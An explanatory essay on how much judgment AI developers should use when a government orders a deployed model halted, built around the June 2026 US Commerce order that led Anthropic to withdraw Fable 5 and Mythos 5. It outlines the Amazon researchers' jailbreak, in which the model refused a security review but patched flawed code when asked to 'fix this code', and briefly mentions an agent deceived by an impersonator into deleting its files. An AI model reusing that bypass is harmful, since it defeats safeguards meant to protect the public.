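# Should AI developers use their own judgment when a government orders a deployed system halted?

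## What a halt order is and what the developer can decide

A halt order is a legally binding government instruction to suspend, restrict or modify an AI system that people are already using. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

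A halt order imposes a legal duty, unlike a government request, which a developer may turn down even if it comes with pressure. It is harder to say how much a company that receives an order should decide for itself. The company could do what the order requires and save its objections for court, or it could first satisfy itself that the order is sensible. The law has names for these two roles, but judges developed them for sheriffs and tax collectors, not software companies.

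### Why the state needs the developer

The companies with the strongest models mostly host them, meaning that they keep each model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on servers they own or rent. A user signs in through an app, or a customer's software sends a request through an API, the interface that lets other programs use the model. The developer's systems check the account, run the model on the request (a step called inference), and send back the output. Rozenshtein points out that the weights of a model offered this way never leave the developer's servers.

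A government that wants the system stopped has nothing to seize from users, and to stop it directly, it would have to work out how to operate someone else's machines. The developer already has the controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says a host can monitor use, limit how many requests a customer sends, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model altogether. These are ordinary measures, and Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, explains why they are enough. A model only produces output. A conventional program turns that output into action, and whoever controls the program can halt it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. Even the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a power specifically to halt AI systems, relies on developers. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order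 them to slow or shut down their models, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Lawyers call a private firm through which the state acts on others an intermediary.

The developer does not have complete control over a deployed model. Anthropic (2026) describes Amazon as its primary cloud provider and sells Claude both directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On Amazon's platform, Bedrock, the developer cannot access the accounts where its model runs, according to *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS offers this as a privacy assurance, but it also means that Anthropic presumably has to get Amazon to withdraw a model from Bedrock. A careful halt order would therefore address the resellers as well.

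A host's controls don't work on copies of a model whose weights the developer has already published, because anyone can download the weights and run them on their own computers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delist a model, which deters casual users, but people who already have a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. A host can also push a fix to every user at once, while the developer of a published model cannot make anyone install one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore treats release as irreversible and focuses on what developers do beforehand. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), any control that remains after release lies mainly with distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy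 the model.

An order to the developer of a published model would therefore stop only the copies that the developer runs itself. Downloadable models also limit what halt orders can achieve against hosted models. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones, so a capability that a state halts at one company may soon be free to download from another.

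### Suspend, restrict, modify

A state can demand three different things of a developer, and they leave it very different amounts to decide.

In a suspension, a regulator orders a company to take its model out of service, say by six o'clock. The company might make a mistake, such as overlooking a product that runs on the same model, but everyone can tell what the order requires and whether the company has complied.

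A restriction keeps the system running for some users or some uses. Suppose the regulator orders the company to cut off customers in one named country. Someone has to decide whether a customer's location means its billing address, where its computers are or where its staff work, and how to treat a multinational with a single office there. If the company cannot sort its users as the order requires, it has to either breach the order or cut off people the order doesn't cover. Anthropic faced that choice in June 2026, because it could not reliably tell its users' nationality.

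Now suppose the regulator orders the company to modify the model so that it no longer helps anyone break into the control systems of power stations. The company could retrain the model, put a filter in front of it or block the whole subject. Each option would hinder legitimate users, including the engineers who defend those systems, to a different degree. It would also be unclear when the job was finished. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it suspects no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that being true. But if it is true, nobody can fully carry out an order to make misuse impossible, and the developer ends up deciding how much protection is enough.

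A suspension order specifies what the developer must do, whereas a modification order specifies a result the developer must achieve. A regulator can make a modification order more precise by including a test, such as requiring that a named laboratory fail to get round the new safeguard within a set number of hours. Without such a test, the developer has to judge whether its changes satisfy the order.

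### Ministerial and discretionary acts

Administrative law has long separated ministerial acts, which an official performs as the law prescribes and without personal judgment, from discretionary acts, which leave the official a choice. The distinction matters most for mandamus, a court's command to an official to perform a legal duty. According to Davis's history of the writ, its uses in English courts included restoring people to public office and correcting errors that involved no discretion. Judges needed the distinction because they would order an official to perform a plain duty but would not make the official's choices.

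*Kendall v. United States* (1838) concerned a duty that left an official no discretion. Congress had directed the Postmaster General to credit two mail contractors with whatever sum the Solicitor of the Treasury found due to them, and he refused to credit part of it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a writ against him. Crediting the money was a "mere ministerial act", since the Solicitor had already decided the amount and the Postmaster General only had to enter it in the books. Even the President had no power to block it.

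The classic test for whether a duty is ministerial comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *State of Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867). It is met when "nothing is left to discretion" because the law imposes one plain, specific task and the facts that trigger the task are agreed or proved. Mississippi wanted the Court to stop President Andrew Johnson from carrying out the Reconstruction Acts, and argued that he had no discretion because he was merely executing a statute. The Court disagreed. The acts required the President to assign generals to military districts and give them sufficient force, which the Court called an executive and political duty. So a duty to carry out someone else's instruction is not automatically ministerial. An order to take a model offline by six o'clock comes close to meeting the test, but an order to give it adequate safeguards does not, because the developer must judge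 what is adequate, much as the President had to judge what force was sufficient.

Cases about officers who enforce other people's decisions are closer to the developer's situation. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Erskine v. Hohnbach* (1871), a tax collector could neither revise nor refuse to enforce an assessment that the assessor had regularly made, but the assessment protected him in return. Arizona still has a similar rule. The Arizona Legislature's *11-447. Service of process regular on its face* requires a sheriff to execute any order that looks regular and comes from a competent authority, whatever went wrong in the proceedings behind it. The protection is limited. In *Abbott v. Yost* (1846), a New York court said that an officer acts at his own risk if the document itself shows that the issuer lacked jurisdiction, but not if it takes outside evidence to show it.

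A developer's lawyers would call the modern version of this a facial check. They read only the document itself to see whether it comes from a competent authority, cites a legal basis and is clear enough to carry out.

A developer's immunity from lawsuits for complying with a halt order matters as much as its duty to comply. Donahue (2025) describes an early American system in which officers were personally liable for discharging duties that the law defined, and argues that this encouraged them to resist orders from their superiors. People who are liable for carrying out a bad order have good reason to read it sceptically. The same is presumably true of companies, so a developer has much more reason to examine the merits of a halt order if its customers can sue it over an unlawful halt than if it has immunity.

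All of these cases concern public officers, however, and apply to a private firm only by analogy. Unlike an officer, a company has customers, owners and revenue at stake. The two also differ in who is harmed by a wrong order. In a tax case, the collector carries out the assessment and the taxpayer bears it, so the taxpayer can still object if the collector has to collect without protest. A developer under a halt order is in both positions, because it carries out an order against its own product. The analogy therefore supports a duty to execute the order promptly, but not the loss of the company's right to object.

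### From execution on receipt to refusal

A developer in a ministerial role carries out a valid order as written, without weighing whether it is wise, while one in a discretionary role decides on the merits whether, how far or when to carry it out. In practice there are more than two positions.

| Role | What the developer judges | What happens to the system meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Execute on receipt | Nothing | It stops at once |
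| Execute after a facial check | Whether the document is in order | It stops when the check is done |
| Seek clarification of errors | Whether the order contains a mistake or a gap | The clear part of the order takes effect; the unclear part waits |
| Comply and contest | Whether the order is lawful and justified, as an argument for the agency or a court | It stops, and stays stopped unless the challenge succeeds |
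| Delay for a review of the merits | Whether the order is justified, before acting on it | It keeps running |
| Refuse | Whether to obey at all | It keeps running until someone forces the issue |

The options involve more judgment from top to bottom, and the most important difference is between "comply and contest" and "delay." A company that complies and contests can strongly disagree with the order and say so publicly, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it keeps the system off during the dispute unless a court grants a stay, which suspends the order while judges review it. A company that delays keeps the system running on its own authority, without a stay.

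A developer that executes halt orders on receipt is vulnerable to anyone who can imitate a government, even though this role looks safest from the government's side. Perez reports a smaller case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's.

Requests for clarification can be hard to judge. A company can fairly ask which of two similarly named models an order means, or ask about a missing deadline. But it could also keep asking questions for two weeks because it dislikes the answer. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the company has already carried out the part of the order that is clear.

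Every role in the table concerns whether to obey a halt order, but a developer with no say over that can still have a great deal of say over how to obey. Someone has to decide which products go down first, whether jobs already under way may finish and what to tell customers. The government seldom knows the system well enough to settle all this in advance. But deciding how to obey can turn into deciding whether to obey, as when a company spends three weeks looking for an orderly way to stop and so refuses the order for that time. A company can also err in the other direction through over-compliance, which means restricting more than the order requires. Some users then lose a service solely on the company's authority.

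### Wrongful halts and missed halts

The two possible errors are a wrongful halt, which stops a system that should have kept running, and a missed halt, in which a system that should have stopped keeps running or stops too late.

Perez finds both wrongful and missed halts with a very simple stopping device, the red button on an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But anyone can press the button for no reason, and the sudden stop can injure people. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared pranksters would misuse them. This led to a missed halt in which a rider strangled when clothing caught in the machinery, and only after that did the authority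 order prominent signs.

A developer that may review a halt order before acting on it can catch a bad order while the system is still running, but it can also delay carrying out a good one.

Whether an order is lawful is a different question from whether the system ought to stop. An order can follow every rule even if the system is harmless, and an agency can break its own procedures while halting a dangerous one. A facial check will catch some unlawful orders, but it does not assess danger, so a company can find no flaw in the document and still take part in a wrongful halt.

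It is hard to know whether missed halts or wrongful halts are more common. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no stop of any kind in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Many of these may be missed halts, although in some cases no stop was possible. The database is also a poor place to look for wrongful halts, because a system that someone switches off without good reason rarely goes on to cause a harm that would be recorded.

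## The US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and withdrew both that Friday night. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, say this was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence). Almost everything known about the private talks between the release and the withdrawal comes from unnamed people on either side, whose accounts conflict on points that matter for judging the company.

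### The release and Amazon's report

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, while Fable 5 was available to everyone. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model's answer when the work looks like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

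Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered a model of this class too disruptive for any existing safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic says that before the launch it worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once, but the company warned that somebody probably would eventually.

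Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says only that Anthropic told officials about the launch several times and that they did not object. An administration official complained that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

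The jailbreak that led to the order came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed their report at Anthropic's request, and *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) relays her description. The researchers gave Fable code with known flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues, but it wrote patches when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the patches. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses.

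Accounts differ on how the report reached the government. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the company had promptly notified Anthropic, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios describes a more deliberate escalation, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share the report and at least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), it was also unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative or because the White House asked.

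### The request to fix or withdraw

NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which draws on Politico's reporting, describes how officials first spent about 24 hours trying to get Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part. On Friday, according to Herrera and Nolan, the administration demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or remove the models from the market.

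An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. If that is right, the deadline passed at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, so it was part of a request, though one that came with heavy pressure. It also left Anthropic little chance to fix the models instead of withdrawing them, since retraining and testing a safeguard in 90 minutes is hardly realistic.

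David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the administration's version in a post on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly". Sacks said he believed this after talking with people inside and outside government, so it is a second-hand account by a supporter of the decision.

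A source familiar with the administration's thinking gave Axios much the same account, saying Anthropic's opening position was that the problem wasn't real and it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, argues that the two sides cannot both be telling the truth and that nothing public shows which one is. But they may disagree about less than that. Anthropic did not withdraw the models when officials asked, because users still had them on Friday evening. The two sides still dispute whether it also refused to work on a fix. A company could offer engineers and explanations while declining to switch anything off, and an official who wanted the model withdrawn that afternoon might well call that a refusal.

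Some weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly did so. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened export controls over access by a foreign entity with Chinese ties, but the source said Anthropic acted without any such threat.

That earlier quarrel makes it harder to know whether a quick fix would have prevented the order. A source who knew the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix Fable or pause access. But Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Semafor, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, also reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos.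 Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. If other worries drove the decision, Anthropic was responding to a request without knowing what would satisfy it.

### The letter and the shutdown

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Lutnick told Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement would last until further notice. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, but gave no reason for the restriction.

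The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a firm that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether letting someone use a hosted model is an export at all. The letter's scope matters more for understanding what Anthropic did. It covered every "foreign person", meaning anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, including people living in the country and Anthropic's own staff. It also covered every destination abroad, so it applied to an American in Paris as well as a French tourist in New York. It excluded only citizens and lawful residents who were inside the United States.

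Lutnick prohibited Anthropic from serving a large class of people without a licence. He did not tell it to switch anything off, but because Anthropic had no licence and the rule applied at once, the letter worked as a halt order for those people.

Anthropic cut off everyone's access to the two models because it could not check nationality in real time and, as it later pointed out, the order took effect immediately. Users lost access by about 10 pm, roughly four and a half hours after the letter came. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

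### How serious the jailbreak was

The two sides were arguing about different things. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An administration official told Axios that rival models were not national-security threats because they did not exceed the standard that Mythos had set. On this view, Fable was a dangerous model restrained by safeguards, and a way around those safeguards was alarming even if the first person to use it obtained little.

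Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what the researchers had found with it. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, it said the technique had revealed a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. At the time, Anthropic was relying on a report that it believed, but did not know, was the basis of the order.

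In a fuller account at the end of June, Anthropic disclosed that Fable had in one case also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which sounds considerably worse than fixing bugs. The company's first statement had left this out. Anthropic says it gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself to support its own defence, but they are specific enough for others who have the report to repeat.

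Moussouris, an outside expert, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report. In a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), she called the result "the model working as intended" for defence. She said Anthropic was not paying her, but it had chosen her as a reviewer and she later signed a letter against the order, so her opinion is not neutral.

She also argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem without making the model worse for defenders. She was about half right. By the end of June Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The fix officials wanted was therefore possible, at least for this one technique, but it made the model somewhat worse for defenders and took much longer than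 90 minutes.

The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of what the Amazon researchers demonstrated. The government interpreted the demonstration as more worrying, but published no technical finding that would let anyone check that interpretation. However, tests on the same few vulnerabilities cannot rule out that a more determined attacker would have got further, and officials may have had information they did not share. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. That would weaken the government's case, but so far the only source for the researchers' view is Anthropic.

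### What Anthropic decided for itself

Anthropic relied most on its own judgment before the letter came. Officials asked it to withdraw a product, and it examined the evidence and decided that withdrawal wasn't justified. No legal duty was yet in force, so the decision was Anthropic's to make. But the company had a financial interest in the outcome, having filed confidentially for a stock-market listing only weeks before, and Sacks accused it of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. It could have paused Fable for a weekend without conceding that the jailbreak was serious. However, a company that withdraws a product whenever an official makes a worrying phone call gives the government a power to halt products that no law provides.

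Anthropic complied with the order while contesting it in meetings with the agency rather than in court. It shut the models down the evening the letter arrived, without first seeking a stay, even though it believed that the government was wrong about the facts and had used a bad process. Senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, according to Herrera and Nolan, and met Commerce officials on Monday.

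The shutdown went further than the letter's wording required. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown, so Americans at home lost a service that Anthropic had not been told to withdraw from them. Whether this was over-compliance depends on whether Anthropic could have obeyed more narrowly that evening. It probably couldn't have for Fable, which had a vast public user base. The case is less clear for Mythos 5, which only a small number of known organisations used, though Anthropic would still have had to find out which of their employees were foreign persons. The penalties also gave Anthropic a reason to cut off too many users rather than too few, because serving one foreign user by mistake could have broken the law, while cutting off an American carried no penalty under the letter.

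Anthropic dissented publicly in the same statement that announced the shutdown. It said that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It called the order a misunderstanding and apologised to customers. The dissent did not keep the system running, but Axios reports that the blog post and the choice of Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", made relations worse. One source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if perfect jailbreak resistance proved impossible, a change of attitude by Anthropic might be enough to settle the matter.

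### Security researchers and officials respond

On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 signatories that evening, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by Tuesday. The signatories agreed that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but said that other models, including Chinese ones, could do similar work, so taking Fable away would hurt defenders more than attackers. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives supporting figures. In a simulated multi-step attack run by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview in three.

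According to Defense One (2026), the signatories recommended a democratic process for making AI rules, and transparent enforcement that gives a company "appropriate time" to fix a problem. They did not argue that developers should be free to ignore the government. A rule giving Anthropic time to fix the problem would have changed its position on the Friday afternoon, when it had to choose between withdrawing the models and defying the request.

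Officials defended the decision and how they made it. A White House official told Axios that the administration had never wanted this outcome but that its "hands were tied". According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was in a separate dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order.

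Someone familiar with the episode told Axios that it had created a licensing regime in practice, because companies would now avoid opposing the White House. If so, the order will affect other developers mainly by changing how they respond to government requests. A firm that saw a rival refuse a request on Friday afternoon and lose its best product that night will probably rely less on its own judgment when it receives a similar request.

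### Amodei's call for a power to block

Two days before the letter, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay calling for the government to have a power of this general kind. He compares advanced models to aircraft and proposes regulating them as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates planes. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

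The government could then "block or deter" deployment of a model if it determined, "in light of third-party assessment", that the risks were unacceptable. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four listed risks and to add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He also wrote that the release of an unsafe model should be "blocked or reversed", so the proposal covers withdrawing models already in use. Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing alongside the essay.

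Critics quickly connected the essay with the order. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, who blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" and wrote that "one reaps what one sows". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, but called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI. Sacks thought Anthropic was inconsistent because it had lobbied for regulating Mythos as a cyberweapon and then dismissed a hole in its safeguards.

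The criticism works against the view that Anthropic claimed a right to the final word, because Amodei had proposed giving that right to the government. It is weaker against Anthropic's objection to this particular order. Cyberattacks are on Amodei's list, and Amazon's researchers were outsiders in a sense, but Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and no law had made it a qualified tester. Lutnick's letter contained no assessment or reasons. Someone can consistently support the government's power to halt a model and still object when it uses that power without a fair process.

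Amodei's proposals leave out most of what Anthropic had to work out for itself that week. He did not specify how quickly a developer must withdraw a model after an adverse finding, whether it may first ask for time to fix the fault, or what it should do if it cannot separate the users covered by an order from other users.

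## Checking whether the demand is binding

A developer that receives a government demand has to find out whether the law requires it to comply, and may have very little time. Anthropic's users lost the two models about four and a half hours after the Commerce Department's letter arrived, and the engineers presumably needed much of that time. The lawyers might realistically get an hour, in which they can settle only part of each of the six things they have to check.

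| Check | What an hour can settle | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an order or a request? | Whether a document commands something and cites a law | Whether an order will follow if the company declines |
| Who issued it? | Whether the sender is genuine and holds the right office | Whether the agency followed its own procedures |
| Under what power? | Whether the cited provisions exist and allow this kind of order | Whether the facts justify using them |
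| Does the power reach this system and these users? | Which products and people the document names | Whether the law really extends to them |
| Is the instruction clear? | What engineers can carry out tonight | What the agency meant by the rest |
| What is the penalty? | The maximum, and when it starts to apply | How strictly the agency will enforce it |

The sequence saves time, because a company that has received only a request need not work out how far a statute extends.

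### Telling an order from a request

The quickest test is to ask the official for the demand in writing and for the law it rests on. An official who has an order can supply both. The tone of a demand is a poor guide to whether it is binding. Officials gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline on the afternoon of 12 June, but as far as anyone has reported they cited no law, so it was still a request. The letter that evening was an order. Lutnick cited legal provisions and wrote, as News Times quotes it, that "you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before any export.

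In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether anyone had invited the developer to pause, restrict or fix the model voluntarily before the letter, and whether the developer had by then received the facts behind the department's concern and a chance to respond.

A company that refuses a request cannot know what will happen next. Anthropic declined to withdraw its models and had an order within hours.

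### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a request that never became an order. Its GPT-5.6 models were not yet public, so this was a delayed release rather than a halt, but OpenAI still had to determine whether it was free to refuse. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to start with a small set of government-approved partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The Information quotes a memo in which Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

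The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected limits this severe, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company sent names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected publicly, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, after more government testing.

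Neither side says OpenAI had a legal duty to wait. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the model a green light, a White House official responded that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements, the first of which OpenAI signed in August 2024.

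The official also pointed to President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which Axios describes as barring mandatory licensing or preclearance. The passage that Perez quotes is narrower. It provides only that nothing in that section of the order authorises such a requirement, so it does not affect any powers Commerce already has under export law. Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, made the same point more bluntly at his House hearing in July. He said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route, according to S&P Global.

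Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan report a related worry, that a company that such a system ruled against would have no published criteria to meet and nothing to appeal against. OpenAI's choice was still reasonable for a business. It gave up 13 days of general sales, while Anthropic refused and lost Fable for nearly three weeks. But OpenAI did have a choice, and it used its own judgment as much as Anthropic had.

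### When pressure becomes unlawful

American law limits informal pressure, at least when officials use it against speech. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission, which had no power to ban anything, sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for the young. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited to check what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed titles, and four publishers sued. The Court held that the commission was in effect running a system of censorship, because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution from public officers.

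The Supreme Court applied the principle more recently in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its regulatory violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not threaten a company with official action to punish or suppress someone else's speech. To tell persuasion from a threat, judges consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

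The GPT-5.6 request is a mixed case on those factors. Lutnick claimed power over access to models of this kind and had used it on a competitor 12 days before he spoke to Altman, so he hardly needed to mention it. But no published account describes an official threatening OpenAI, and the company had been showing the government its plans since before the Anthropic order. Kessler's remark about tools came after the release, so it would be more useful evidence for the next company that receives a request.

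A bigger obstacle is that these cases are about suppressing speech. The government would reply that it wanted to keep hacking tools away from adversaries and didn't care what opinions the model expressed. A court would also have to decide to what extent offering a model counts as speech, which is far from settled. A company would have a much stronger claim if an official threatened it over what its model told people about an election.

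Users who challenge government pressure on a company can also struggle to prove that the pressure caused the company's decision, as in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social-media users complained that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court refused an injunction by six votes to three, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had often exercised their own judgment, so the plaintiffs could not show that particular officials had caused particular removals or were likely to cause more.

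Someone locked out of GPT-5.6 in June would have had much the same problem. OpenAI had called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability", which sounds like a business decision, and the White House says the decision was OpenAI's. The First Amendment binds the government, so the user could not invoke it against OpenAI, and a provider's terms of service usually allow it to restrict a product. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, had Lutnick's letter to challenge, and one of them sued 11 days after he sent it.

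The company is usually in the best position to prove pressure, because its staff took the calls. But it may also be the least willing to sue, because it will soon need the regulator again. Similarly, in *Bantam Books*, the Court allowed publishers to sue because a distributor that loses a few titles has little reason to go to court. A developer that gives way to a request can still record who asked and what they said about the consequences, and can tell users that the government asked. OpenAI did tell its users. If it had withdrawn access and blamed technical problems, they would not have known there was anything to challenge.

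### The sender and the cited powers

Once there is a document, someone has to confirm that it is genuine, preferably by calling the agency on a number the company already had. They also have to check that it comes from an office with authority over the rules it cites. Lutnick's department administers the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, through its Bureau of Industry and Security. His letter therefore passes this check easily, while a letter from the Treasury Secretary citing the same regulations would fail it.

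It is much harder to tell from outside whether the agency followed its own procedures. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that they believe the law requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler may well have been right to testify that other agencies did not need to review the order, but that doesn't settle how Commerce came to classify the models as emerging technology. Anthropic had no way to find out on a Friday evening whether Commerce had followed the required process.

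The Anthropic order was fairly ordinary in form, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls its breadth unprecedented. According to the same article, Commerce has fairly regularly sent "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters name specific customers, and a public rule often follows. Rozenshtein notes that a letter imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs.

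Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's letter went well beyond that and covered every foreign person in the world. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anyone who compared the letter with the regulation could have spotted the mismatch within an hour.

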